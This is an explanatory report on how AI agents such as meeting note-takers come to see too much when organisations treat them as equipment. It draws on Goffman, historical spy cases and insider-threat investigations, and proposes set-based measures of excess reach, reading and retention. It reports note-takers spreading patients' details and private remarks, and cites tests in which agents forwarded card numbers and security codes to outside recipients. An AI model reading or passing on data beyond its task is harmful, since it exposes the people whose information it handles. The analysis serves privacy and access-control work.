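# How AI agents come to see too much when organisations treat them as tools

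## What does it mean to treat a participant as a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using software such as mail, search and file storage. Organisations use agents to take minutes, sort inboxes and search shared drives, so the agents read much of what employees write and say. Organisations have long-standing habits for limiting what people hear and read, such as keeping guest lists, requiring clearances, locking cabinets and checking who is in the room before speaking. An organisation that treats an agent as equipment may never apply those habits to it. People have made a similar exception for one another, speaking freely in front of servants and technicians they would not have confided in.

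### Two meetings

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met by video for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. A transcription program, Otter.ai, joined the call and recorded it. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the program was running on the account of a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, it picked up the meeting link from his calendar. After the meeting, it emailed 65 people a summary and access to the transcript, which contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients discussed.

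The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician's AI agent attended rounds even though he had stopped attending when he left. If he had dialled in himself after fifteen months away, somebody would very likely have asked why he was there.

Perhaps nobody at the rounds noticed the program, though, since it recorded without notice. A New Jersey lawsuit describes people who had every reason to know that a note-taker was running. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), a law firm's briefing, covers the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her in a video meeting on 3 February 2025. The note-taker, Fireflies.ai, kept transcribing after she left and later gave her a transcript that included her colleagues' conversation about replacing her. One of them hoped for "a relatively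 strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call...* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, an administrator had switched the note-taker on for that meeting. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If they are right, three company representatives waited for the human outsider to leave, then talked candidly in front of a recorder that one of their own staff had started.

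Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes a new workplace hazard in which employees drop off a call, the AI assistant stays, and the whole team receives a transcript of the gossip. The article quotes a lawyer who increasingly advises companies on such mishaps. The lawyer's account shows that the problem recurs, but not how often.

### Goffman's non-person

The sociologist Erving Goffman called someone in the note-taker's position a non-person, "someone for whom no consideration need be taken". The term appears in his doctoral thesis, *Communication Conduct in an Island Community* (1953), for which he spent about a year between 1949 and 1951 on a Shetland island, watching how people behaved in conversation at its hotel, in its billiard room and at its dances. The thesis describes several ways to exclude someone from a conversation. People can keep their distance,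 or they can rely on a shared courtesy in which the bystander gives no sign of listening and the speakers sometimes censor what they say. When speakers treat the bystander as a non-person, they talk without censoring themselves, even though the bystander can hear just as well.

His fullest example is the maids who waited at table in the hotel and in the homes of the gentry. Diners often went on talking while a maid served them, and said things they would ordinarily have kept from an outsider. One lunchtime, with a maid in the room, the new doctor remarked that the islanders had "nothing whatever in their minds". Table bells let diners summon a maid without interrupting their conversation, and her uniform of black dress and hair net made it easier to see only her function.

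The maids were listening. One told Goffman, "They say things in front of me as if I'm not there". She passed on the guests' complaints about breakfast to the hotel's owners, and breakfast grew from egg and porridge to three or four courses. She kept other things she heard to herself, not telling even her closest friend. The guests had no say in what she repeated or to whom. Servants were useful to spies because people overlooked their presence in the same way.

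A starker case comes from a study of a psychiatric ward that Goffman quotes. A patient had something confidential to tell the investigator and looked for an empty room. In the living room she found another patient twirling a thread. She remarked on the other patient's presence, shrugged and told the secret anyway. She had checked for listeners, as security training tries to teach people to do, but decided that this one did not matter.

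Goffman extended the idea beyond servants. He wrote that a growing number of technical personnel at formally organised gatherings had this status and went along with it, including stenographers, cameramen, reporters, plainclothes guards and "technicians of all kinds". He also distinguished deliberate exclusion from automatic exclusion. Islanders who ignored foreign fishermen in the billiard room did so on purpose, to convey dislike, and grew self-conscious while doing it. People with low ceremonial standing are excluded without thought. Only this automatic exclusion applies to machines, because nobody ignores an automated note-taker to convey dislike.

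*Between women* (Rollins, 1985) describes domestic service from the worker's side. Judith Rollins drew on forty interviews and her own work as a cleaner for ten employers around Boston, and part of one chapter is about invisibility. On her first day in one large house, she was cleaning the kitchen beside her employer when the woman's sixteen-year-old son came in to make a sandwich. Mother and son talked about where he had been the night before, whom he had seen and how angry his father was. Then he asked whether cats took vitamins, and his mother said she didn't think so. Rollins knew that cat vitamins existed but kept quiet because she sensed that the family expected her to. She called the feeling "being there and not being there". Because the family didn't think of her as someone listening, they revealed private matters in front of her and missed an answer she could have given.

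These observations come from particular households and one island. They show that ordinary people behave this way with nothing unusual at stake, but not how often. Goffman also recorded many examples of the opposite. Some diners paused until the maid had left the room, and others drew her into the conversation. A maid who was treated as a non-person at lunch could be treated as an equal at a wedding.

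The comparison between servants and software is also imperfect. Goffman was writing about respect. A tactless remark in front of a maid mattered to him because it signified that her feelings did not count, and any leak of information was a by-product. With software, the leak is the whole concern, and one safeguard is missing. Goffman's maids helped to keep up the fiction of privacy by appearing to pay no attention and by not lingering near the table, which voice agents do not do. *Everything Counts* (2025), an analysis of video recordings of French speakers with voice agents, found that people had to cope with an agent that treated any utterance as addressed to it, including remarks that two humans made to each other. A meeting recorder is quieter, but it is no more selective about which remarks it picks up.

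Star and Strauss (1999) had already applied the idea to workplace computing. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, they used the making of a "non-person" in domestic work to think about systems that support cooperation at work. They were concerned with labour that goes unseen, while this report is concerned with what the unseen participant sees.

### Tool and party

An organisation treats a participant as a tool when it counts the participant as equipment, so nobody asks whether it should be present or what it learns. People may still ask what the tool costs, whether it works and whether the vendor is sound. An organisation treats a participant as a party when it decides whether the participant should be present and what it may know, and records that decision.

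Both words describe conduct, not consciousness, moral standing or rights, and the cases above show that these are separate matters. Rollins was plainly a person, yet her employer's family treated her much as it might have treated the dishwasher. Conversely, the Ontario commissioner's office recommended that the hospital put a "lobby" on every virtual meeting that deals with patients' health information, with the host approving each participant by hand. A note-taker waiting in that lobby would be treated as a participant, and the host could admit it or turn it away without holding any view about its inner life.

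Calling an AI agent a tool also does not determine its legal status, although courts have faced a related question. Clifford Chance reported that a US court rejected Otter.ai's argument that it was merely a service provider to the people in the meeting.

### The vocabulary of access

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a software function such as "read file" or "send email", takes in the result, and either continues or stops. (Engineers call these functions "tools", which is a different sense of the word from treating a participant as a tool.) A note-taker that joins a meeting, transcribes it and emails a summary is a simple agent whose routine hardly varies. A more general agent chooses its own steps, so the person who sets the task may not know beforehand which files it will open.

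The *context window* is the text available to the model as it produces its next output. It holds the user's request, the instructions from whoever built the agent, and whatever the functions have returned. Anything in the window can influence what the model writes next, even if it is irrelevant to the task. The window is temporary, but logs, transcripts and memory files can preserve its contents long after the task ends.

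A *permission* is a setting that allows an account to take a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading one mailbox or deleting files in one folder. An agent that works through its user's account has *inherited permissions*, meaning it can open everything the user can. *Standing access* is a permission that stays active after the task that justified it has ended. The departed physician had standing access because he was still on the meeting invitation, and his note-taker inherited that access.

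Under the need-to-know rule, access requires a reason tied to the work, as well as any clearance or technical permission. A nurse whose login opens every chart in a hospital still shouldn't read a neighbour's chart unless her work requires it. The rule depends on somebody asking for the reason, and nobody asks when a participant is treated as a tool.

*Least privilege* is the system design principle that a program or user should get only the permissions its task requires. Under need-to-know, people judge whether there is a reason to share information. Least privilege is applied through a system's settings, so that an agent asked to book a room can open the calendar but not the payroll. These settings are less precise than the reasons for access, since an agent may need one message in a mailbox when the available permission may cover the whole mailbox.

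### A measure of overexposure

To make "the agent sees too much" precise enough to test, let *N* be the set of items that a task needs, *R* the items that the agent can reach, *S* the items that it reads, and *K* the items that it or its surrounding system keeps afterwards. The agent is overexposed if *R*, *S* or *K* contains items outside *N*.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the agreed date of a supplier's visit. The answer depends on four messages. Three are among the 40,000 in the manager's mailbox, and the fourth is in a colleague's mailbox, which the agent cannot open. The agent searches the manager's mailbox, reads 25 messages, and stores ten of them in its memory, including the three relevant ones.

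| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess reach | *R* minus *N* | 39,997 messages |
| Excess reading | *S* minus *N* | 22 messages |
| Excess retention | *K* minus *N* | 7 messages |
| Shortfall | *N* minus *R* | 1 message |

The shortfall matters as much as the surpluses. *N* may contain items outside *R*, in which case the agent may give a wrong date even though it can reach 39,997 irrelevant messages. Cutting *R* indiscriminately makes the shortfall worse. Good access control adds the missing items to *R* and removes those that are not in *N*.

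An agent can read only what it has access to, and it normally keeps only what it has read, so excess reach sets the upper limit on excess reading and retention. An agent may ordinarily read far less than this limit, but a mistaken instruction or an attacker can make it read much more within seconds. Raw counts can also mislead because one medical record matters more than a thousand newsletters, so the measure has to weight items by sensitivity.

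Lin and colleagues offer a precedent for defining the problem as a difference between sets. Their running example is a user who asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and send them to an auditor. The file-reading function returns the entire record, and the agent forwards the card number and security code as well. They define the over-exposed data as

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

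The definition counts data that the agent read from the source and transmitted, excluding anything the task required or the user meant to send. In tests of five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, 759 of 2,337 runs sent such data to an outside recipient. This definition applies only once data leaves the user's circle of trust. The broader measure counts the card number as excess reading as soon as it enters the context window, even if the agent never passes it on.

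*N* is the hard term to determine, because deciding which data a task requires takes judgement. Lin and colleagues had several language models vote on it, which is a workable method but still relies on judgement. Search adds to the difficulty, since an agent, like a human assistant, often cannot tell which message holds the date it needs until it has opened several that do not. Zero excess reading is therefore an unreasonable target for many tasks, and the measure works better for comparing two ways of setting up the same task.

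In the Ontario case, *N* was empty. The physician no longer had any part in the rounds, so every word his note-taker captured was excess, and the retained copies spread from the transcription service into colleagues' mailboxes. The New Jersey case depends on what the task was. If the note-taker was there to document the dismissal, everything after Waninger left was excess reading. If the company also wanted notes of the discussion that followed, the reading was proper, and the mistake was giving her the transcript.

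### The claim to be tested

The suspicion that organisations repeat an old mistake with AI agents contains two causal claims. The first is that when people treat an agent as a tool, nobody asks what it should see, so it sees more than it needs. The second is that this overexposure causes harm.

Either claim could be false while the other was true. Agents might have wide access because narrow permissions are tedious to set up, or because users want an assistant that can find anything. If so, an organisation that treated its agents as parties would give them just as much excess access. The Ontario breach partly supports this rival explanation. The hospital had left a person on the invitation for more than a year before any software used it, a careless offboarding mistake that didn't depend on how anyone viewed software. The New Jersey allegations fit the tool-status claim much better, since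 the people on that call apparently changed what they said when one listener left but ignored the other, who was still there.

An agent might read thousands of messages it doesn't need without harming anyone, and restrictions might do more harm through missed information than they prevent in leaks. Showing that excess access is harmful therefore requires evidence of damage that narrower access would have prevented. Showing that it results from treating agents as tools requires evidence that access shrinks when an organisation starts holding its software to the requirements it already sets for visitors.

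## What do spy cases show about servants, secretaries and office equipment?

Intelligence services have long recruited valets, housekeepers and typists, because such people handle a great deal and attract little suspicion. If people see too much because they are treated as equipment, the cases should show somebody failing to ask about a servant what they would have asked about a guest. If this excessive access does harm, something of value should also have reached an enemy. The best-known case clearly shows the failure to ask, but it is harder to tell what damage resulted.

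### The ambassador's valet

In 1943 Sir Hughe Knatchbull-Hugessen, the British ambassador to neutral Turkey, needed a valet. Elyesa Bazna had been doing household and car repairs in Ankara for Douglas Busk, the embassy's first secretary. The written details he had given Busk about himself left out that a German businessman, Albert Jenke, had dismissed him for reading Jenke's mail. Nobody checked the details. Busk recommended Bazna to the ambassador, who hired him assuming that somebody had checked his background. The Turkish secret service apparently warned the embassy about Bazna, though it is unclear when.

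The ambassador began taking secret papers home at an earlier post in Riga and continued to do so in Ankara. Bazna, who knew about locks, used impressions of the key to the ambassador's document box to make copies, and photographed the papers while his employer slept, bathed or played the piano. On 26 October 1943 he approached the German embassy and asked for £20,000 for two rolls of film. Ludwig Moyzisch, the Nazi intelligence officer there, became his handler, and the German ambassador, Franz von Papen, chose the code name Cicero for his eloquence.

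Over the next few months Bazna sold papers about the Allied conferences in Moscow, Cairo and Tehran and about British efforts to bring Turkey into the war. One document mentioned Overlord, the coming invasion of France, and carried the BIGOT marking, which restricted it to a named list of readers. It did not give the date or place of the landings.

Bazna does not neatly fit Goffman's idea of a non-person, because the ambassador, Knatchbull-Hugessen, noticed him and evidently liked him. After lunch Bazna sang German songs while the ambassador accompanied him on the piano, and by one account he stood guard at the study door to keep visitors out. So the ambassador did think about who should get near his study, but he seems never to have considered whether Bazna should.

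Investigators may have had the same blind spot. Around the turn of 1944, Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Bern, passed on a warning that a spy called Cicero was working from a British embassy. British intelligence reportedly indicated to the Americans that the valet, Bazna, spoke no English and was "too stupid" to be a spy. Bazna spoke English with difficulty but said he could read it at a basic level, and he didn't need to understand documents to photograph them. The remark is second-hand, and other British officials took him more seriously. They planted a forged Cabinet paper in the embassy, with a false signature of the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, but the trap failed. Bazna gave notice that same month and later left without trouble.

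Even in retrospect, the valet was treated as a minor figure in his own spy case. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* quotes the ambassador's 1971 obituary in *The Times*, which attributed the almost daily photographing of top secret documents to "Hugessen's Albanian valet" without naming him.

### The secretary in the German embassy

Moyzisch's own secretary, Cornelia Kapp, was reporting to the Americans. *Footnote to Cicero*, an account by Heatts that the CIA released in 1994, tells her story from the recollections of the American who smuggled her out of Turkey. Kapp's father was a German consul general, and the embassy hired her largely as a favour to him. She disliked the Nazi regime and wanted to get to America. Through a dentist, she met an American diplomat and offered information in exchange for passage. The American ambassador made no promises but accepted the information. Kapp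 supplied lists of German spies across the Middle East and other material that Moyzisch had cabled to Berlin.

Kapp could say much less about Cicero. When a man using that name telephoned, usually on a Friday, Moyzisch became very excited, everyone had to leave, and the code room was locked. She could give the Americans the code name and the pattern of the calls, and tell them that the business was important and concerned the British. She also tried following the two men but never got a good look at the spy.

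That winter, a valet in the British residence whom nobody suspected could photograph what he liked. In the German embassy in the same city, a secretary was also spying and had not yet come under suspicion, but she could not identify the source because Moyzisch sent her out of the room. He did not have to suspect her to take this precaution. It was imperfect, since she could tell from being sent out that something important was happening, but it kept from her the one fact the Americans most wanted.

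Heatts writes that the Americans passed Kapp's information to the British, who did nothing about it as far as she knew. The forged Cabinet paper suggests that somebody at least tried to respond to a warning, whether Kapp's or another.

### A careless institution

The ambassador's behaviour was less unusual than it looks. *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’* (Lomas and Murphy, 2023), a history of British diplomatic security, describes similar openings at other posts. In Rome, Italian intelligence recruited the Costantini brothers, long-serving servants in the embassy's offices, who photographed documents, including code and cipher books, and gave the Italians duplicate keys to safes. One brother, Francesco, also worked for Soviet intelligence from 1924. After the embassy dismissed him in the early 1930s, he carried on spying because he still had access through his brother Secondo, who kept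 his job there.

In Berlin, a British intelligence officer discovered that the ambassador's German porter could go anywhere in the official residence whenever the ambassador was away. The porter had more access than he needed, but there was little sign that anyone had exploited this, and he is not known to have read anything he shouldn't have. His access would have gone unrecorded if no one had happened to inspect the residence.

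Technicians had similar freedom. According to a report on the Washington embassy in July 1945, staff were still escorting outside workers through the cipher room, against all instructions. The burglar alarm there was permanently out of order.

These cases support the idea that organisations overlook people of low standing, but the same history also offers a good deal of evidence for another explanation, that the Foreign Office was careless about everybody. Before 1940 it had no clearly defined security function, and between the wars one overworked official looked after the codes, locks and safes of every British mission abroad. Some of the worst leaks came from its Communications Department. Ernest Oldham, a cipher clerk there, sold cables to the Soviet Union from 1929. The office dismissed him for drinking in 1932, but like the Ontario physician who stayed on the hospital's invitation list,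 he kept his access, and he could still get into the building until his death the following year.

The Foreign Office did not scrutinise people of high social standing either. Lomas and Murphy quote a former diplomat, Robert Cecil, who recalled that the pre-war service saw no need for security within its own ranks because it trusted the class it recruited from. Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two officials from that background, defected to Moscow in 1951. The Foreign Office had let social status decide whom it questioned, both when it ignored what servants might learn and when it trusted diplomats as gentlemen, so paying more attention to servants alone would not have removed Maclean.

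### The Confederate household

The American Civil War provides harsher examples. White Southerners held some four million people in slavery, and owners discussed the war in front of the enslaved people who drove their carriages and waited at their tables. The comparison with AI agents concerns the owners' mistake in talking so freely, and does not liken enslaved people to software. Enslaved people were held captive by those they overheard, understood what was said, and decided what to do with it, often at the risk of their lives.

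Mary Chesnut, a diarist close to the Confederate president's wife, Varina Davis, saw that white people were making a mistake by talking freely around Black servants. "People talk before them as if they were chairs and tables," she wrote, in a passage quoted in a HistoryNet article on the Davis household. She wondered whether the servants' silence meant they were stupid, or whether they were wiser than their owners and biding their time. Yet in 1864 she still wrote that people like her believed in their own servants.

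Richmond's white authorities required Black residents to have passes to move about in the evening and made them clear their churches within half an hour of a service. They paid far more attention to where Black people went than to what anyone said in front of them over dinner. People can guard access to a building much more closely than access to a conversation.

In May 1863 General Robert E. Lee called Black Southerners "the chief source of information to the enemy". Rose, a CIA operations officer, quotes the remark in *Black Dispatches*, a history of Black Americans' work for Union intelligence, and adds that Confederate officials and officers tended to ignore personal servants when they talked about the war. The Union appears to have counted on this. Allan Pinkerton, who ran intelligence for one of its armies, sent John Scobell, a freed man, into the South posing as a cook, labourer or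 food vendor, and sometimes as a white agent's servant.

But Lee's remark covers much more than overheard talk. Most of the reports that Union soldiers called "Black dispatches" came from questioning people who had escaped slavery about what they had seen. In June 1863 a young man named Charlie Wright described Confederate troops passing through Culpeper, Virginia, on their way to Maryland. He could identify more than a dozen regiments, and Union intelligence officers confirmed his descriptions against their own records. Rose credits him with convincing the Union commander to shadow Lee's army, which led to the battle of Gettysburg. The case is well documented and had large consequences, but it is weak evidence that people were indiscreet in front of servants, because anyone can see an army on a public road.

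For that, three other cases seem more promising, and each has a weakness.

William Jackson was an enslaved coachman whose owner hired him out to Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president. He left because his owner planned to sell him further south, and he reached Union lines in May 1862. Rose infers that his information was valuable, since a general telegraphed it to Washington at once. But the museum historian Coski, in *Seizing – and Speaking Out for – Freedom*, notes that the general himself called it "interesting gossip", and concludes that Jackson was not really a spy and provided little or nothing of military value. According to The Daily Beast's *The Black Spies in a Confederate White House* (2016), Jackson reported that Davis's wife, Varina, thought the rebellion was "about played out" and that Davis complained about his generals. This is good evidence that the Davises spoke carelessly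 around him, but it does little to show that this caused harm.

Mary Bowser's story is the reverse, with great harm alleged and little evidence. In Rose's telling, she was a freed woman who worked as a servant in the Davis residence for the Union spymaster Elizabeth Van Lew, read papers as she cleaned and remembered them word for word. HistoryNet traces the documentary claim that Bowser was a Union agent to one man, a baker named Thomas McNiven who was prone to exaggeration. After the war, Van Lew obtained the official records of her own activities and destroyed them. Research by the historian Elizabeth Varon points to a real woman behind the legend, Mary Richards, whom the Van Lew family had once enslaved. Richards wrote in 1867 that she had been "in the service so long as a detective", and she told stories of intrigue in the Confederate White House during a talk in New York. She probably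 did work for Van Lew's network, but nobody now knows what she learned inside the Davis house, if she worked there.

In 1905 Varina Davis denied that any such spy could have existed, partly because, she said, she had employed no educated Black woman. HistoryNet calls the denial disingenuous, since several of her servants could read, including Jackson. The denial is weak evidence about Bowser either way, but it suggests how firmly an employer could hold assumptions about what servants could understand.

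The third case, Mary Touvestre's, would be the most useful if the evidence for it were stronger. By Rose's account, she kept house in Norfolk, Virginia, for an engineer who was helping to convert a captured ship into the Confederacy's first ironclad. She overheard him talk about the project, stole plans he had brought home and took them to Washington, which led the navy to speed up work on its own ironclad, the *Monitor*. The story fits the theory better than Jackson's because it links loose talk and papers taken home to a military effect. It deserves less weight, though, because Rose was writing more than 130 years later, and the same article warns that missing records make much of the information in this field hard to substantiate.

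### Secretaries in Bonn

A secretary receives papers as part of the job, whereas a valet comes across them by living near them. During the Cold War, East Germany's foreign intelligence service specialised in recruiting secretaries in Bonn, the West German capital. It sent men, later nicknamed Romeos, to court single women who worked for ministries and politicians. Some of the women copied documents for a lover or husband, not always knowing which government he served. Dagmar Kahlig-Scheffler met one of these men on holiday in Bulgaria in 1973. She later became a secretary in the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office, and passed on papers until her arrest in 1977.

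Other secretaries were agents from the start. Johanna Olbrich, an East German agent, worked for the West German politician Martin Bangemann under the identity of another woman, Sonja Lüneburg. She disappeared in August 1985, while he was economics minister.

West German officials ran security checks on staff in sensitive posts, so somebody had asked whether these women should be there. That weakens the common account of these cases, in which powerful men simply failed to notice the women. East German intelligence understood that access depends on a person's work and has little to do with rank or pay. A minister's secretary needs to see many of the minister's papers, so much of her reading was not excess. The harm came from what she did with the papers afterwards, since openly deciding that a participant may see something doesn't prevent them from passing it on.

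### A carving and sixteen typewriters

People can be suspected of listening, but two objects in American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union were used to eavesdrop for years without anyone suspecting them.

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the US Great Seal. It hung in the study of his residence for seven years, under four ambassadors. The carving contained a small metal cavity with a thin membrane and an antenna, but no battery or wires. When Soviet operators outside aimed a radio beam at the building, voices in the study made the membrane vibrate, which altered the signal that the antenna sent back. The device emitted nothing when the beam was off, so ordinary searches missed it. Technicians found it in 1952 while the ambassador, George Kennan, dictated aloud to prompt the eavesdroppers to switch on the beam.

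In 1984, under Project GUNMAN, the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old machines home for inspection. X-rays revealed an implant hidden in a metal bar inside an IBM Selectric typewriter. Investigators eventually found sixteen such machines from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad, some dating back to 1976. The implant sensed the movement of the parts that selected each character and transmitted the results by radio. Strong encryption did not protect the embassy's cables, because staff typed the text before it was encrypted.

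The carving and the typewriter posed different problems. A wall carving doesn't need to hear anything, so every word it picked up was excess. It was a gift from the host government, and moving it from the study to the hall could have solved the problem. A typewriter can't work without receiving every keystroke, so the only remedy was to control where the text could go next and who handled the machine. AI agents raise both problems. A note-taker that stays in a meeting after its work is done resembles the carving, while an agent drafting a confidential letter is closer to the typewriter, because it needs the text to do its job.

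These bugs also differ from AI note-takers in that hostile engineers hid them and the diplomats had no idea that the objects could listen, whereas people buy an AI note-taker because it can listen. The bugs show that people can forget about equipment that captures what they say or type, but not that people will ignore a recorder they know is running.

### How much damage, and whose fault?

Heatts's claim that Germany never used Cicero's information goes slightly too far. Von Papen drew on it while he was working to keep Turkey out of the war, and he succeeded for a time. But Berlin made little use of the documents, even though they came from an ambassador's own box. Officials there distrusted such a steady supply, and the photographs were so clear that they wondered whether one man could have taken them. Von Papen and the German foreign minister also disliked each other. These suspicions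 and quarrels limited the harm to Britain, but no ambassador could have counted on them.

Stewart Menzies, the wartime head of British foreign intelligence, later claimed that Cicero had been under British control all along. If so, the case would be an example of deception, not carelessness. Little in the record supports his claim, and the government's own account to Parliament suggests otherwise.

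The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, gave that account to the Commons on 18 October 1950, after Moyzisch had published a book about the affair. According to Hansard (1950), the official record of parliamentary debates, Bevin said the valet could not have photographed the papers if the ambassador had followed the rules on the custody of secret documents. Lomas and Murphy agree that the ambassador had ignored advice to keep the papers in a safe.

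Bevin's answer seriously challenges the idea that the trouble lay in how people saw the valet. On his account, the ambassador needed to lock things up, and nobody needed to think harder about servants. The same rule would have worked just as well against a burglar or an inquisitive guest. As a minister, Bevin had reasons to prefer an explanation that blamed one man rather than the system, and Bazna, who reportedly also got into the ambassador's safe, might have defeated some of the precautions. Still, a household servant would have found it much harder to reach papers left overnight in the embassy's offices.

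The two explanations may not be fully separable. An ambassador is unlikely to leave an open box of secrets beside a visiting diplomat, and he can leave one in his bedroom only if he overlooks the valet who lays out his clothes. But this ambassador had been taking papers home since his time in Riga, years before he met Bazna, and nobody recorded what he was thinking. The Cicero case shows that a custody rule would have limited the damage whatever the ambassador thought of his valet, but not how much the valet's status contributed to the breach.

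Another member, Mr Paton, asked why the government sent details of highly secret military operations to ambassadors in countries like Turkey. If Knatchbull-Hugessen did not need to know about Overlord, then he already had too much access, and Bazna gained it through him.

Even if every account were perfect, selection would still be a problem, because the cases include only spies who were caught, who confessed or who later became the subject of a book. Servants who overheard secrets and kept quiet, like the Shetland maid who did not tell even her best friend, left no file. Successful spies are missing too. Rose notes that the Confederate secretary of war destroyed virtually all his intelligence files in 1865, and that none of the 24 memoirs by self-proclaimed spies and spy-catchers of that war had a Black author. Without a count of the households that employed servants and lost nothing, we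 cannot tell from these cases how often servants leak secrets, or whether valets leak more often than diplomats.

### What the well-documented cases share

The evidence is stronger for Cicero, the Costantini brothers, the carving and the typewriters than for Bowser or Touvestre. In all four cases, the person or object that leaked the secret had a legitimate reason to be near it. A valet has to enter the ambassador's bedroom to dress him, and an office servant has to move around the office. The organisation approved their presence but never separately considered what it put within their reach. In Bazna's case, Busk and the ambassador each had a chance to consider this, and each left it to someone else.

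The Costantinis' photographs and the typewriters' transmissions also left the originals where their owners expected to find them. Bevin first told the Commons that no documents had been stolen, only photographed, then conceded under questioning that a photograph "is the same thing". For the owner, copying is worse than theft in one respect, because an empty folder would raise the alarm.

Perhaps for that reason, routine internal checks did little to expose the leaks. Bazna's employers could watch him every day, but they learned what he had done from the Germans who had bought his film. The National Archives' *Cicero 19*, a catalogue entry for MI5's file on the affair, records that the facts emerged when German prisoners were interrogated. Searchers found the Great Seal bug after reports of American voices on the airwaves, and the bugged typewriters after a warning that another country had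 found bugs in its own equipment.

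## What do insider-threat studies show about support staff with wide access?

Most organisations employ IT technicians, whose accounts can often open a great deal that has nothing to do with the repair they are making. A technician is an *insider*, meaning anyone or anything with authorised access that could harm the organisation, deliberately or by accident. Researchers have collected hundreds of insider cases. In one recent American case, investigators also established who noticed the technician, when they noticed, and what they did about it.

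### The airman who maintained the network

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing. He received top-secret clearance in June 2021, and his job gave him access to JWICS, a network that carries top-secret intelligence. From about February 2022 he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform. He typed out paragraphs at first, then around January 2023 began posting photographs of documents, which he had taken home because he feared being caught copying at work. Defense One (2023) reported that he leaked hundreds of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

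The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) examines how Teixeira's unit handled secrets and leaves the question of his guilt to the courts. It found that technicians need to get into a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content or products". So the set of items Teixeira needed for his maintenance work, *N*, contained no intelligence reports, while the set he could reach, *R*, included whatever he could find on JWICS.

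Some of his colleagues believed that a clearance and a login amounted to approval to read anything on the network. The inspector general called this mistake "conflation of classified system access" with need-to-know. Official guidance had encouraged the mistake. Under a 1995 executive order, the person handing over information judges whether the recipient needs to know it, which works well enough for a paper folder. On a network, readers fetch documents themselves, and there may be no one to refuse them. Some security standards had also required readers to acquire only what their work requires, but others had not.

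Under an effort known as "know your why", the unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission and why the network mattered. The inspector general judged this improper, because the briefings contained more highly classified material than the purpose required and made it harder to question anyone's need to know. The motive was reasonable, and technicians at wartime Los Alamos seem to have worked better once they were told what their work was for. But the briefings also meant that a colleague who saw Teixeira reading an intelligence report could suppose his interest was approved.

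Colleagues repeatedly noticed what he was doing. In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret sites and told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing. On 15 September a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he read intelligence reports. He was ordered to shred the note and to "cease all research where he did not have a need to know", but nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it. In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some himself with information he should not have had. His superiors again told him to stop. On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him again. Security officials then received a much reduced account of the problem, without the supervisors' memos. Three people who understood their duty to report him deliberately held back, and some in the unit feared that security officials might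 "overreact".

Teixeira is therefore a poor example of Goffman's non-person. Unlike the ambassador in Ankara, Teixeira's colleagues asked whether he should be reading these things and correctly concluded that he shouldn't, but his permissions stayed the same. The inspector general estimated that proper reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. It couldn't have prevented roughly the first five months of leaks, because he started posting before anyone in the unit is known to have raised a concern. Only narrower access could have prevented those, and only for material he obtained through the network rather than at a briefing.

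He had even more freedom at night. When there was no intelligence mission, a crew of three worked alone in the top-secret facility, mainly watching the heating and air conditioning and answering the telephones. Maintenance rounds could leave one of them alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

Much of this looks like general carelessness, as it did at the Foreign Office, and the failings applied to everybody, not only to technicians. Members of the wing described trusting colleagues without checking their access, leaving terminals unlocked and letting people follow one another through secure doors. Of the 199 people who gave inspectors their views, 80% thought the security training was ineffective. The wing's leaders focused on processing clearances and granting access, and gave too little support to the programme for protecting information.

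According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*, the Air National Guard disciplined fifteen people, up to the rank of colonel. The wing's commander lost his post, and other units took over the intelligence group's mission. The reforms included stricter enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and paper records, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, and better training. The announcement calls clearance and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". It doesn't include the number of accounts that lost access, which would be the best evidence that the distinction had changed anything.

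### A systems administrator and a senior agent

Edward Snowden worked for the National Security Agency through contractors, for part of that time as a systems administrator, and in 2013 gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. He said he acted because he objected to the agency's surveillance. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, classes his case as a leak, her term for giving secrets to the press or the public. Administrators need broad permissions to move, copy and repair files, and on many systems anyone who can copy a file can also read it. This makes the separation that the inspector general wanted in Teixeira's unit hard to build.

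Robert Hanssen, by contrast, was an FBI agent who had run a unit at headquarters. William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, led the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which investigated how Hanssen had spied for so long. In *Reforming the FBI in the 21st Century*, Webster (2002) told the Senate that Hanssen had given the Soviet Union and Russia vast quantities of national security information over 22 years. Hanssen passed on about 26 diskettes holding some 6,000 pages, much of it from the Automated Case Support system, the bureau's database of investigations. Senser stressed in *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* that Hanssen had no need to hack anything, because his ordinary permissions let him browse.

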